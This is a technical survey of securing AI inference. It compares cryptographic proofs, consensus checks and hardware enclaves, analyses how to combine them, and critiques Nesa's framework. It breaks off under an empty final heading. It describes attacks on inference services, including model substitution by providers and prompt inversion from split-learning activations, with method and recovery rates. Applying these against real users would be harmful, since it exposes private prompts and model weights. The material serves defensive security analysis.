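# Combining proofs, consensus and enclaves to secure AI inference: guarantees or a higher price of attack

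## What proofs, consensus and enclaves each promise

AI inference means running a trained model on an input to get an output. Large models need costly hardware, so most people send their prompts to a remote machine run by somebody else. Researchers on secure inference want to give these users better grounds for trust than the operator's reputation, and they use three main kinds of defence. A cryptographic proof shows mathematically that the model ran correctly. A consensus check has several machines run the same computation and compares their outputs. A hardware enclave is a sealed part of a processor that isolates code and data even from the machine's owner. Several published designs combine these defences in layers.

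A patient who types her symptoms and medicines into a remote service wants the answer to come from the model the service advertises, and she wants nobody else to read what she typed. The first property is integrity, which means that the output is what the agreed model produces on her input. The second is confidentiality, which covers her prompt, the answer and, for the company that trained the model, the weights (the learned numbers that determine what a model does). A service can provide either property without the other. It could run the right model and sell every prompt to an advertiser, or keep every prompt private and answer with a cheaper model.

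*Sable* (Solberg, 2026) points out that a client cannot tell from the returned text which model wrote it, whether someone cut the answer short, or whether the provider stored the weights at lower precision than advertised.

### The parties, and what each could do wrong

The provider runs the model and has the most obvious motive to cheat. *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (Pal, Zahran and colleagues, 2026) describes the plainest form of model substitution, in which the provider returns results from a weaker model in place of an expensive one. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026), a single-author preprint, lists other forms: coarser number formats, skipped parts of the network, dropped early turns of a long conversation, a different hidden system prompt, a smaller budget for reasoning, and a cached answer to an earlier, similar question. Each of these saves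 the provider money. Some degradation is accidental, and Tinfoil (2026), a company that sells inference inside enclaves, mentions misconfigurations that silently lower quality. The provider can also read the patient's prompt, or copy the weights if they belong to someone else.

The model owner trained the model, and may also be the provider or may rent machines from another company. NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* describes a three-way distrust when the owner rents: the owner fears that the infrastructure operator will steal the weights, the operator fears that the workload carries malicious code, and the data supplier fears both of them. An owner can also sell a poor model under a good name. Checks on how the model is run won't catch this, because the poor model is the one the parties agreed to run.

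The checker may be the patient, an auditor, or another node (one machine in a network). A checker can approve results without examining them, collude with the provider, or raise false alarms. If checking means re-running the prompt, the checker can usually read it too.

The hardware maker matters only in designs that use enclaves, where it matters a great deal because it puts a secret signing key into every chip. Anyone who obtains such a key can certify an unsealed machine as sealed.

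Users can misbehave as well. They can attack the host through a hostile workload, or deny having received a correct answer to avoid paying. They can also collect evidence about the weights. Each of Sable's proofs reveals a little about the computation, and Solberg estimates that about 20,000 such proofs would leak a closed model's weights. He therefore restricts the system as built to models with public weights. People outside these roles may also interfere. Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026) mentions a reseller between user and provider who swaps in a cheaper model, and an attacker who alters the text.

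### Proofs: commit, run, prove, verify

The provider first publishes a commitment, a short value that fixes the weights without revealing them. It usually builds this with a cryptographic hash, which changes if any weight changes, and nobody knows how to find two different sets of weights with the same hash. The provider then runs the model on the prompt and keeps the intermediate values, called the trace. It computes a proof from the trace. Roughly, it writes the whole computation as a very large system of equations, which the trace satisfies only if every step followed the rules, and then compresses the claim that it holds values satisfying all the equations into something far smaller than the trace. The checker runs a verification program on the prompt, the answer, the commitment and the proof.

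*Hollow-LLM Attack* (2026) gives the exact rule for this last step. The program accepts when there exist weights that open the commitment and make the declared architecture produce that output on that input. The rule requires only that such weights exist, regardless of how much work the provider did or which machine it used.

*NanoZK* (Wang, 2026) shows how to prove a large computation in manageable pieces. A transformer, the usual design of a language model, is a stack of blocks, each taking the previous block's output as its input. Wang's system proves each block separately. Each proof carries one digest of the values that entered the block and one of the values that left it. The verifier checks each proof, checks that the outgoing digest of one block equals the incoming digest of the next, and checks that the last digest matches the answer. If a provider tampers with the values between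 two blocks, the digests won't match.

Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) describes a working prototype that Anthropic's Frontier Red Team built with collaborators at EPFL, MIT and StarkWare. The provider commits to the weights once per model, which takes about 39 minutes, and that commitment serves roughly 16 million requests. Each request then gets its own proof, which takes many times as much computation as the inference. The client downloads the 6.5 MB commitment once. It also downloads a proof for each request, which is about 19 MB for a request of 1,024 tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes).

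The proof gives the patient integrity. If it is also zero-knowledge, it reveals nothing about the weights beyond the truth of the claim, which protects the model owner against curious checkers. It does not give the patient confidentiality against the provider. Wang states that the provider sees the prompt in the clear, as in any ordinary cloud service.

Proofs rest mostly on mathematical assumptions, namely that certain problems are too hard for any realistic computer and that nobody can find collisions in the hash function. Solberg counts four kinds of evidence a provider could attach to an answer (trusted hardware, re-execution by others, statistical fingerprints of the computation, and proof), and argues that only proof rests on cryptographic assumptions alone. Anyone can also check a proof years later without the weights. Solberg's argument holds for the theorem, but a deployed system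 also assumes that the program matches the theorem. Help Net Security reports that Anthropic does not promise this for FlashProve, where the paper, the formally verified protocol and the running code are three separate versions of the system.

### Agreement: voting, and waiting for an objection

A consensus check needs less mathematics. Several nodes run the same prompt through the same model, and the system accepts a result if enough of them agree on it. This also promises integrity, provided that enough nodes are honest and the honest ones don't share a fault that makes them all wrong in the same way. Confidentiality gets worse unless something else protects it, because several machines see the prompt instead of one.

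Rounding makes it harder to judge whether nodes agree. Computers round the results of floating-point arithmetic, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different sum. Different GPUs add in different orders, so two honest nodes can disagree in the last digits. This is usually harmless, but it occasionally changes the choice of one token, and every token after that may differ. A designer has to force identical arithmetic on all nodes or decide how much disagreement to tolerate.

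Full replication is also expensive, which is the main objection to majority voting for large models in *TAO* (Yao, Su and colleagues, 2025). *VeriLLM* (2025) describes a cheaper variant, which works because a language model must write an answer one token at a time, while a checker who already has the whole answer can process all its tokens together. According to the paper, re-verification costs about 1% as much as inference. Many protocols need an honest majority in every small committee that votes on a result, but VeriLLM claims to need one only across the whole network. That condition is easier to meet, because a random draw can give a small committee a dishonest majority even when most of the network is honest.

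In an optimistic check, the provider posts a result, and the system treats it as correct unless someone objects within a fixed period. The scheme comes from refereed computation, in which two parties make conflicting claims and a referee with limited computing power determines who is right. According to *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), the scheme is also the basis of several blockchain systems that move computation off the main chain.

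TAO, the system by Yao and colleagues, shows the steps in detail:

1. The provider runs the model and posts a hash that binds together the weights, the structure of the model, the prompt, the answer and some details of the hardware.
2. A challenge window opens. If it closes with no objection, a coordinator releases the user's payment and the result is final.
3. A challenger who has re-run the prompt and found too large a difference opens a dispute, and the coordinator freezes the provider's deposit. The provider splits the computation into parts, and the challenger points to the first part whose output looks wrong. They repeat this on that part until a single operation remains.
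4. A check against the theoretical limits of rounding error settles the matter or, where that is too loose, a small committee votes. The loser pays.

Narrowing down the dispute makes this practical. If each round halves the disputed part, a computation of 4,096 operations takes twelve rounds to reach a single operation. In *Verde* (2025), the referee compares the two sides' records of that operation and re-runs it only if it cannot tell from the records who is lying. When nobody objects, there is almost no overhead; Yao and colleagues measured 0.3% extra latency on an eight-billion-parameter model.

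The scheme then depends on at least one watcher being online, having the model and the prompt, and owning hardware comparable to the provider's. *Game of Coding* (2026) notes that designers call these watchers "fishermen" and "watchtowers". They need not be honest, because a false challenge fails at the final step. But a result may go unchallenged because nobody checked it. The patient also reads her answer at once, so if the challenge window closes tomorrow and a challenger wins, she may get her money back but will already have taken the dose.

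### Enclaves: measure, attest, release keys, run

An enclave, or trusted execution environment, runs the model in memory that the host's operating system and administrators cannot read. When the machine starts, the hardware computes a digest of the code it has loaded, called the measurement. It then produces an attestation, a statement identifying the running code, signed with a hardware key. According to a second NVIDIA post, on the speed of its enclaves, the company fuses this key into the GPU at manufacture and never exposes it to software. A verification service compares the signed evidence from the GPU and the main processor with a list of known-good values. If they match, a key broker releases the secrets, such as the key that decrypts the model's weights, into the protected memory. The model runs only after the secrets are released.

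Enclaves are the only one of the three families that can hide the patient's prompt from the company that runs the machine. They can also hide the weights, and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* presents the technique as protection for both. Enclaves provide some integrity too, but indirectly. Attestation identifies the program, and the client infers that the right program gives the right answers. If the program loads its weights from a disk after the measurement, attestation doesn't show which weights it loaded. Tinfoil's Modelwrap addresses this by borrowing the first step of a proof system, a commitment to the weights. Tinfoil publishes the commitment, binds the inference server to it, and lets the client's software check that the server uses the committed model.

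Attestation also differs from proof in its timing. NVIDIA describes the attestation handshake as typically a one-time event at startup, so it adds no delay to individual requests. It therefore provides evidence about the machine's state at startup, but does not provide specific evidence about the answer the patient received later.

Enclaves require trust in the hardware maker. Song breaks this down into trust in the vendor's root keys, its firmware, and the hardware's resistance to side channels (leaks through timing, power use and the like). Researchers have broken enclaves before, so this trust can be misplaced.

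Vendors themselves exclude many threats from their guarantees. NVIDIA says its architecture doesn't protect against flaws in the application. If the inference server inside the enclave has a bug that shows one user's text to another, attestation will only confirm that the buggy server is running. The architecture also doesn't protect availability, so the operator can refuse to start the workload or stop it partway through. Customers must secure network connections and storage outside the enclave themselves. Wang's proof system also excludes denial of service. Of the defences discussed here, only redundancy helps against it, because other machines can answer when one stops responding.

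### Guarantees and cost barriers

People use "secure" to make two different claims. One is a guarantee that a specific attack will fail against any attacker within stated limits, under stated assumptions, except with a stated probability. The other is that there is a cost barrier, meaning the attack would cost the expected attackers more than it is worth to them.

NanoZK offers a small example of a guarantee. The attacker tries to get the verifier to accept a wrong answer, and is assumed to have a realistic amount of computing power. A model of 32 blocks needs 34 partial proofs, one per block and one for each end of the model. Wang allows each proof a failure chance of 2⁻¹²⁸ and adds twice the proofs' combined total for the links between them, so the soundness error (the chance that a false claim passes) is at most 3 × 34 × 2⁻¹²⁸, or about 3 × 10⁻³⁷. If that figure held for each separate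 try, a forger who made a billion tries a second for a century would still have a chance of about one in 10¹⁸, however much he stood to gain.

As an example of a cost barrier, suppose that a provider leaves a $10 deposit and that the system randomly picks one answer in a hundred for full verification, called a spot check. A provider caught cheating loses the deposit, a penalty known as slashing. If substituting a cheaper model saves one cent per answer, cheating costs ten cents on average to gain one, so a sensible provider stays honest. But if one particular false answer is worth $20 to somebody, the expected penalty is still ten cents, and the false answer gets through 99 times in 100. The barrier deters a provider who wants to save on electricity, but not someone who stands to gain much more from a false answer.

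The line between a guarantee and a higher price of attack is not always clear. Solberg gives Sable a soundness error of 2⁻¹⁰³, which is a guarantee, but 30 of those 103 bits come from a proof of work. This is a puzzle that takes a forger about a billion hash computations per attempt, so it only makes forgery more expensive. An enclave guarantees that no outsider can read its memory while the chip is intact, but whether the chip stays intact may depend on what an attacker will pay for laboratory equipment. A consensus check can also carry a guarantee if the majority is honest, which depends on how much it would cost to buy the majority. So it is usually more useful to ask what a guarantee assumes than whether a system has one.

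### Four ways to combine them

A description of a system as a combination of a proof, a consensus check and an enclave is incomplete without the rule for turning their three verdicts into one. There are four possible rules: all three must accept, two of the three must accept, any one acceptance is enough, or the user or the system picks which one to use for each task.

The rule for combining the checks matters at least as much as the quality of each check. Suppose each check passes 1% of forged answers and rejects 1% of honest ones, and their errors are independent.

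| Rule | What an attacker must defeat | Forged answers that pass | Honest answers that fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| All must accept | All three | 1 in a million | About 3% |
| Any one suffices | The weakest | About 3% | 1 in a million |
| Two of three must accept | Any two | About 0.03% | About 0.03% |
| Menu | The one in use | 1% | 1% |

Independence is a strong assumption and does a lot of work in that table. The second column does not need it.

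A system is layered against a given attack if an attacker who beats one defence still has to beat another. Requiring all three checks to accept an answer meets this definition, though it also rejects more honest answers. Requiring two out of three gives weaker layering, since the system survives one broken check but not two. A system that accepts an answer when any one check passes is not layered. This rule keeps the service running when a component is down, which may be a good reason to choose it, but each added check gives a forger another way to get a false answer accepted. A system that offers several defences but applies only one to each request is not layered either, and if the provider has a say in the choice, it will pick the one it knows how to beat.

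An optimistic check fits awkwardly into any of these rules because it accepts an answer unless somebody challenges it. In a two-of-three vote, it counts as one vote for a forged answer if nobody is checking. *Optimistic TEE-Rollups* (2025) combines an enclave with bonded challenges and random spot checks, but only the answers that somebody re-runs have any protection beyond the enclave.

All four rules concern integrity, where there are verdicts to combine. Confidentiality is different because no later vote can undo a leak of the patient's list of medicines. It depends on how many machines saw the list in the clear. A system that requires a valid proof, a matching committee and a good attestation has three layers of protection against a false answer, but only the enclave protects her prompt from a provider who wants to read it. If the committee's machines work outside enclaves, the system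 loses that protection too.

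## Which attacks one published framework stops

Nesa is a startup that runs AI models on other people's machines and coordinates those machines with a blockchain. *Towards Secure and Private AI* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) describes its framework, which includes proofs, consensus checks and enclaves. The framework also hides prompts in two ways, with a proprietary encryption scheme and with split learning, in which the user's device runs the first layers of the model and sends only the resulting numbers to other machines. Large models don't fit on one ordinary machine, so Nesa cuts them into shards, usually runs of consecutive layers, and gives each shard to different nodes.

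### Three options on a menu

For critical tasks, such as medical diagnosis and large financial decisions, Zhang and colleagues recommend proofs to check the model and homomorphic encryption (computing on data while it stays encrypted) to hide the data. For everyday tasks, such as filtering spam, they recommend consensus and split learning, which are faster and use fewer resources. Enclaves, which handle both checking and hiding, are an alternative for either kind of task. Zhang and colleagues write that using enclaves removes the need for proofs and homomorphic encryption.

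The framework mostly offers a choice between options, so their strengths do not add up. Each option also has little layering, because it assigns one defence to integrity and another to confidentiality. Under the critical option, an attacker has to beat only the proof to forge a result, or only the encryption to read private data.

The paper also describes enclaves as "orthogonal" to the other methods, which suggests that a user could combine them. A node could in principle generate proofs inside an enclave, but the paper presents the enclave as a replacement for the other methods. One advantage of Nesa's design is that the user chooses the defence, so a cheating node can't direct a request to the one it knows how to beat.

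### Who is assumed to be honest

Zhang and colleagues assume that most nodes are honest. The dishonest ones may collude, run a different model or return random data. A central server collects the results, checks them and reports truthfully, but it also tries to learn about the nodes' models.

The options rely on different assumptions. A consensus check needs an honest majority in every small committee that votes on a shard, which an honest majority across the whole network doesn't ensure, while a proof needs no honest majority at all. A thousand colluding nodes can't forge a proof more easily than a single node with the same total computing power. The stated threat model leaves out a node that does its work correctly but also reads the prompt. The discussion of enclaves does cover that danger, listing user data among the things to hide from node operators.

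The options also differ in who may see the weights, so a model owner who switches between them is trusting different people. In the proof option, each node owns its weights and keeps them secret from the server. In the consensus option, several nodes must hold the same weights. In the enclave option, the server (there called the orchestrator) sends the weights out, and the enclaves hide them from the people who run the nodes.

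### Attacks against defences

In the table below, "stopped" means that the defence relies only on standard cryptography and correct software, and "if" introduces a further assumption. Except in the row about a lying server, the entries are for an honest central server, as Zhang and colleagues assume.

| Attack | Proof | Encryption scheme | Consensus | Split learning | Enclave |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
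| A node substitutes a cheaper model | Stopped | Open | Stopped if most of each committee is honest | Open | Stopped if the hardware holds |
| A node alters one output | Stopped | Open | Stopped if most of each committee is honest | Open | Stopped if the hardware holds |
| A node reads the prompt | Open | Stopped if the scheme is secure | Open | Open | Stopped if the hardware holds |
| Somebody steals the weights | Stopped if the activations don't leak them | Open | Open | Open | Stopped if the hardware holds |
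| Nodes collude on a false answer | Stopped | Open | Stopped if most of each committee is honest | Open | Stopped if the hardware holds |
| The central server lies | Stopped if the user checks the proof herself | Open | Open | Open | Stopped if the user deals with the enclave directly |
| A node refuses to answer | Open | Open | Stopped if enough other nodes answer | Open | Open |
| The agreed model is harmful | Open | Open | Open | Open | Open |

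Every attack in the table except the last meets some defence, but no request gets the defences in all five columns. The critical option gives a request the first two, and the everyday option gives it the third and fourth. A patient who uses the everyday option is protected against a minority of cheating nodes and some outages, but the nodes can still read her prompt and copy the weights, and the server can still lie to her. With enclaves, most of the protection depends on the hardware.

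The "stopped" cells in the proof column come largely from the sum-check protocol. Most of a language model's work is matrix multiplication. The prover restates a claim about a matrix product as a claim that a polynomial's values, added up over every combination of zeros and ones in its variables, equal a certain total. The checker then replaces one variable at a time with a random number, and each time the prover has to supply a simpler polynomial that fits its earlier statements. A false claim passes a round only if the prover's wrong polynomial agrees with the right one at the random point. The chance of this is at most *d*/*N*, where *d* is the polynomial's degree and *N* is the number of values the random number can take. For matrices of 4,096 by 4,096 there are 12 rounds and the degree is 2, so with *N* = 2¹²⁸ the total chance is at most 24/2¹²⁸, or about 7 × 10⁻³⁸. Other parts of the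 proof, such as the commitment to the weights, add their own small chances of failure.

Although a zero-knowledge proof reveals nothing more about the weights, the curious server can still learn about them from the results the nodes send it. If a shard were a single linear layer 4,096 numbers wide, a server that saw 4,096 independent inputs and their outputs could solve for the weights with school algebra. Real shards have nonlinear steps between their linear layers, which make this much harder, but the proof does not add to that difficulty.

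The consensus cells are based on a plain vote on each result. Zhang and colleagues also propose a looser version, which compares statistics of the outputs, such as the mean and standard deviation, with a benchmark. This could reveal a node that always runs a cheaper model, but it is badly suited to catching a single altered answer. If the statistics cover many requests, one changed prescription in ten thousand will hardly affect them. Zhang and colleagues give no error rates for this test.

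The threat model assumes that the server doesn't lie, but two of the designs could do without that assumption. A proof can be interactive, with the checker choosing the random numbers, or non-interactive, with a hash function generating them. The patient can check a non-interactive proof herself, so she need not believe the server's report. For enclaves, Zhang and colleagues mention that users could verify the nodes directly, but in their step-by-step procedure the orchestrator verifies the nodes, sends them the data and the model, and collects the answer, all from outside any enclave. A dishonest orchestrator could read the prompt or hand out a cheaper model. The orchestrator also checks each enclave while it is still empty, so this check can't show which model is loaded afterwards.

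As for harmful models, the authors write in their abstract that consensus helps against hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact). It can help only a little, because five honest nodes that run the same model on the same question with the same settings will produce the same false statement and agree on it.

### Proving a smaller model

Zhang and colleagues report that, when they wrote, proving one run of a 13-billion-parameter model on 2,048 tokens took about 15 minutes, while the model itself needs less than a tenth of a second per token. One of their ideas for speeding up proofs is to use a draft model, which guesses what the large model would write and is typically 20 to 50 times smaller. If proving time shrank in proportion, 15 minutes would become 18 to 45 seconds.

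Draft models normally speed up inference. The small model proposes several tokens, the large model checks them together and replaces the wrong ones, and the user loses nothing. Zhang and colleagues suggest proving only the draft model's run. They cite a top-1 accuracy of up to 82%, so even in the best case the draft model's first guess would differ from the large model's token about 18 times in 100.

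The value of such a proof depends on which answer the patient receives. If she receives the draft's answer, the proof is valid, but it certifies the small model. If the service advertised the large model, this is model substitution despite the valid proof. If each token independently had an 0.82 probability of matching the large model's, a ten-token reply would match in full only about 14% of the time (0.82¹⁰).

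If she receives the large model's answer, the proof covers a different computation. A checker could compare her answer with the proven draft and accept it when they mostly agree, but an honest 200-token answer would differ from the draft in about 36 places, and a provider that changed "5 mg" to "50 mg" would add perhaps one more. A provider that never ran the large model and returned the draft's text would match the proof perfectly, and so would look better than an honest provider.

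Zhang and colleagues defend the shortcut by saying that it won't degrade performance too much. That may well be true of the text's quality for many uses, but it doesn't show that the agreed model ran. The "stopped" cells in the proof column are therefore correct only if the node proves the full model. A service could use the shortcut honestly by publishing a commitment to the small model and selling the answers as that model's.

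### What nodes can read in split learning

In split learning, the raw prompt stays on the user's device, and the nodes receive only activations, the lists of numbers that one layer passes to the next. Zhang and colleagues say this gives a reasonable level of protection and describe it as a way to "encrypt" the data (their quotation marks). But it uses no key, and the layers that scramble the data are often public.

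*Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) cites SIPIT, a mathematical result that no two prompts produce the same activations at a model's last layer. In that case, the activations contain everything in the prompt, and privacy depends on how hard it is to recover the text from them.

Recovering a prompt from the activations a node receives is fairly easy. *Prompt Inversion Attack against Collaborative Inference of Large Language Models* (Qu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) names Nesa among the companies that split models across participants. The attacker in the paper is a node that does its job correctly, keeps a copy of the activations it receives, and knows the weights because the model is open. In these models, the activation at each position depends only on that token and the ones before it. The attacker can therefore try candidates for the first token, run each through the public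 layers, compare the results with the activation it received, keep the best match and move on to the next token. Trying the whole vocabulary at every position would take too long, so the attack uses a list of about 20 candidates, half from an approximate inversion of the activations and half from a small language model's predictions of the next word.

They tested the attack on Llama-65B, an open model with 65 billion parameters, which they split among four participants. The last participant had to work back through 60 layers and recovered 88.4% of the tokens in a set of airline reviews, compared with 22.8% for the best earlier method. It also recovered about two thirds of the names and other key terms exactly. The second participant, which had to work back through only 20 layers, recovered 92% of the tokens. The attack also recovered more than 90% of the tokens in medical records.

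Keeping the weights secret would help, but perhaps not enough. In *Prompt Inference Attack on Distributed Large Language Model Inference Frameworks*, Luo, Yu and Xiao (2025) studied attackers who know only the parts of the model they host. Such an attacker can also send prompts as a user, record the activations that reach its node, and use these examples to train a program that turns activations back into words. With unlimited queries, the attacker recovered over 90% of the text, even if the training prompts came from a different field than the victim's. With few queries and no training text, it still usually recovered more than half.

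Running more layers on the user's device barely helps defend against the attack. In *Defense Against Prompt Inversion Attacks*, Noorbakhsh, Khalili and Sehatbakhsh (2026) moved the split in a 32-layer model from layer 4 to layers 8, 12 and 16, and the share of medical text the attacker recovered fell from 84.7% to 80.7%, 80.2% and 81.1%. Adding noise works only at levels that ruin the model's answers. The next table gives their results on medical notes with the split at layer 4. Perplexity measures how badly the model predicts real text, so lower is better.

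| Defence | Tokens recovered | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.1% | 17.3 |
| Weak Gaussian noise | 68.7% | 21.4 |
| Strong Gaussian noise | 26.7% | 4,222 |
| Keeping only the 256 main components | 82.6% | 26.5 |
| Trained adapters | 51.0% | 60.1 |

The adapters are the paper's own defence, small added modules that pass the activations through a narrow bottleneck on the user's device. They tend to hide rare words, such as the names of drugs and diseases, better than common ones, which helps protect patients' privacy. The 51% figure may slightly overstate their protection, because elsewhere in the paper it is the result for an attacker trained alongside the defence, while one trained afresh reached 53.7%. At the harshest setting, the fresh attacker still recovered about 35%, and perplexity rose to 83. Zhang and colleagues foresaw some of this trade-off, letting users add noise under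 differential privacy, a formal method for limiting what outputs reveal, but warning that it lowers quality.

The key-value cache can leak information, as can activations in transit. While a model writes, each node stores intermediate results for earlier tokens in this cache to avoid computing them again. *Privacy Leakage from Recurrent State in LLM Inference* (2026) describes earlier work in which a provider recovered the prompt from the cache of a single layer. Every node hosts at least one layer. In Zhang and colleagues' formulas, the nodes also run the model's last layer, so whoever hosts it can largely work out the answer as well.

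Combining split learning with consensus makes this worse. Voting can't detect a node that copies a prompt but returns correct results, and it requires several copies of each shard. With four shards and five nodes on each, 20 machines receive activations from the patient's prompt, and any one of them can try to recover it. If each node had a 5% chance of being a snoop, independently of the others, the chance of at least one snoop would be 64%, compared with 5% for a single provider.

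### What Nesa has changed since

Nesa has become more careful in some of its claims. The first version of the framework paper was titled *Complete Security and Privacy for AI* (2024), and the later title drops "complete".

Nesa made a larger change in *Why Privacy Matters in Decentralized AI*, a page of its later documentation. There the company argues that no single method solves the problem for large models, and that only a "hybrid stack" of lightweight encrypted computation, secure sharing and verifiable proofs can. It says that enclaves move trust from the node's operator to the hardware maker and aren't a full solution, although the 2024 paper had offered them as a substitute for everything else. It rejects differential privacy as protection for individual prompts, and it sets the goal that nodes should never see intermediate states, which plain split learning can't meet. These are real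 corrections, but the page's objection that enclaves have only 128 to 512 megabytes of secure memory is dated. That limit applies to older processors, not to the GPU enclaves that the 2024 paper describes.

The defences in a hybrid stack of this kind still mainly do separate jobs. The encryption hides the prompt and the proof checks the answer, so an attacker who wants only to read the prompt, or only to falsify the answer, may still have only one defence to beat.

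Nesa's other material comes closer to layering in the strict sense. Its *whitepaper* describes an end-to-end system "powered by ZKML", or zero-knowledge proofs of machine learning. Its *Technology* page describes a single pipeline in which nodes run the model inside enclaves, reach consensus on the result, and report it on the blockchain in a private transaction that uses a zero-knowledge proof. A verifiable random function, a lottery that anyone can check, picks the committees. If the proof covers the inference itself, and the system requires both a valid proof and committee agreement, a forger has to beat several defences at once. But the page describes the proof as part of the transaction, and a proof that the committee's result was reported properly would not protect against a committee that agreed on a wrong one. The page also advertises flexible aggregation of results, so the rule for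 accepting an answer may differ between applications.

The 2024 framework describes Nesa's encryption scheme as proprietary, calling it Sequential Homomorphic Encryption in the main text and SVE in an appendix. Nesa gives more detail in *Model Agnostic Hybrid Sharding For Heterogeneous Distributed Inference* (2024), which describes its Sequential Vector Encryption. This method randomly transforms the outputs of selected linear layers and reverses the transformation before the next operation. Anyone who has the values after that reversal has ordinary activations, with all the problems described above.

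*Encrypted Large Model Inference* (Buban, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents a different scheme, Equivariant Encryption. Nesa transforms the model once, in advance, so that it takes scrambled inputs and gives scrambled outputs, which only the user can unscramble. No node should ever see the plain text. In tests on Llama 3.1 8B, the scrambled model ranged from slightly faster than the ordinary one to about 9% slower. Fully homomorphic encryption, by contrast, causes a slowdown of 10,000 to 1,000,000 times, according to Nesa's documentation.

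The evidence for its security is much weaker than for homomorphic encryption, which relies on mathematical problems that cryptographers have studied for years. Buban and colleagues base their scheme's security on a "large combinatorial space", meaning that there are too many possible scramblings to try them all. This is true with a vocabulary of up to 128,000 tokens, but it's a weak argument. A cipher that swaps the letters of the alphabet has about 4 × 10²⁶ possible keys, yet people can solve it by hand because some letters are more common than others. Buban and colleagues discuss attacks that use word frequencies and improve a guess step by step, and they argue that a large vocabulary makes these impractical. They give no proof of security and report no experimental attacks on the scheme.

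Their analysis also concentrates on an attacker who sees only scrambled inputs and outputs. But a node in the network runs the transformed model and, if the model is an open one like Llama, can download the original weights and compare the two. The authors say that direct algebraic attacks are infeasible, but they don't work through this comparison. Until somebody does, the prompt cell in the encryption column depends on the assumption that the scheme is secure.

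## The case that a combination can carry a guarantee

Nesa's newer encryption scheme has no proof of security, but a combined system can have one. Cryptographers have proved theorems about combinations for decades, and several apply to the parts of an inference service.

### Robust combiners

Suppose a company has two encryption schemes. One is secure if factoring large numbers is hard, and the other if computing discrete logarithms is hard. Nobody has proved either assumption, so the company wants a single scheme that is secure if at least one of them is true. Harnik, Kilian and colleagues (2005), in *On Robust Combiners for Oblivious Transfer and Other Primitives*, call such a construction a robust combiner. A (*k*, *n*)-robust combiner takes *n* candidate schemes for a task and builds one scheme that does the task securely if at least *k* of the candidates do, even if the user doesn't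 know which ones. Amir Herzberg had studied the same idea earlier under the name "tolerant construction".

One very simple combiner works on one-way functions, which are easy to compute and hard to reverse. Given two candidates *f* and *g*, it runs them on separate random inputs and returns both outputs, so that *F*(*x*, *y*) = (*f*(*x*), *g*(*y*)). Reversing *F* means reversing both *f* and *g*, so *F* is hard to reverse as long as at least one of them is.

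The guarantee only makes the combination about as strong as its strongest part. Harnik and colleagues give the example of TLS, the protocol behind secure web connections, which used two hash functions together so that it would stay secure if one were broken. They add that, as the cryptographer Antoine Joux had shown, joining two sound hash functions in this way need not be more secure than using either one alone.

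Whether a combination is robust can also depend on the attacker. Herzberg's *Folklore, practice and theory of robust combiners* examines the cascade, which encrypts a message with one scheme and then encrypts the result with another. The cascade is robust against an attacker who can have messages of his choice encrypted, but not against one who can also keep asking for decryptions of anything except the ciphertext he wants to read. If the outer scheme is weak, he can remove that layer, re-encrypt the inner ciphertext to produce a different outer ciphertext, and ask for its decryption.

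For some tasks, the usual techniques fail. In oblivious transfer, a sender holds two messages and a receiver picks one. The sender must not learn which one she picked, and she must learn nothing about the other message. Given two candidate schemes, the sender could split each message into two random-looking halves and send one half through each scheme. This protects the messages if either scheme works. But the receiver must enter her choice in both schemes, so a leak in either one exposes it. Harnik and colleagues prove that no combiner of the ordinary kind (which they call "transparent black-box") can turn two candidates into a secure scheme when one of them may be broken. They give an efficient construction for three candidates of which two are sound. The difficulty arises because each party needs protection from the other, as a patient and her provider also do.

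### When every check must accept

The case is easy to make for integrity. Let *S* be the statement "this answer is what the committed model produces on this prompt". A system runs *n* checks, each of which tests *S*, and accepts the answer only if all of them accept. Suppose *S* is false and a forger gets past check *i* with probability at most *ε*ᵢ. The forger succeeds only by getting past every check, including check *i*, so his chance of success is at most *ε*ᵢ. This is true for every *i*, so his chance is no greater than the smallest *ε*ᵢ.

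The argument does not require the checks to be independent. Independence would allow multiplying their error rates, which is how three checks that each pass 1% of forgeries together pass one in a million in the table of rules above. Without independence, the guarantee is only that the three together pass at most 1%. But if one of them is a proof with an error of 10⁻³⁷, the combination has at most that error, however bad the other two are. In Harnik and colleagues' terms, requiring every check to accept gives a (1, *n*)-robust combiner for integrity.

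One of the proof's two conditions is that every check tests the same statement. If a cryptographic proof covers a small draft model while a committee runs the full one, a forger who lies about the full model needs to fool only the committee.

The other condition is that each error rate still holds while the other checks are running. It usually does, because an attacker who faces only one check could run the others on his own machine and learn whatever they would have revealed. This reasoning fails if the layers share a secret. For example, if one check depends on a random number the attacker must not know and another layer writes that number to a log, the pair is broken even if each check is sound when tested alone.

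### Universal composability

*Universally Composable Security* (Canetti, 2001) offers a general way to rule out bad interactions of this kind. The method starts from an ideal process in which all parties hand their inputs to a perfectly trustworthy third party, who computes the results and hands them back. For inference, the patient would hand in her prompt and the model's owner the weights. The trusted party would run the model and give the answer to the patient alone. The provider might learn the length of the prompt. This description is the specification, so nothing it allows counts as an attack.

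Canetti counts a real protocol, which has no trusted party, as secure if an attacker can do no more damage to it than in the ideal process. More exactly, for every attacker on the real protocol there must be a simulator, meaning an attacker on the ideal process, such that no observer can tell the two apart, except with negligible probability.

The observer, which Canetti calls the environment, stands for everything outside the protocol, including its users, other protocols and other copies of the same one. It chooses the inputs, sees the outputs and can exchange messages with the attacker at any point during the run. This last ability is the main change from older definitions, where the two could communicate only before and after the run. According to Canetti, some natural protocols satisfy an older definition but become insecure when just two copies run at once under a coordinated attack.

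Protocols that meet the stricter definition obey a composition theorem. A designer can build a large system as if the trusted party existed, prove that system secure, and then replace the trusted party with the real protocol. The system remains secure even when any number of other protocols run at the same time. So a designer who combines a proof, a committee and an enclave need not analyse every possible interaction between them, provided that each provably meets an ideal specification. That specification must be more precise than "the enclave is secure".

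### What a theorem about enclaves must specify

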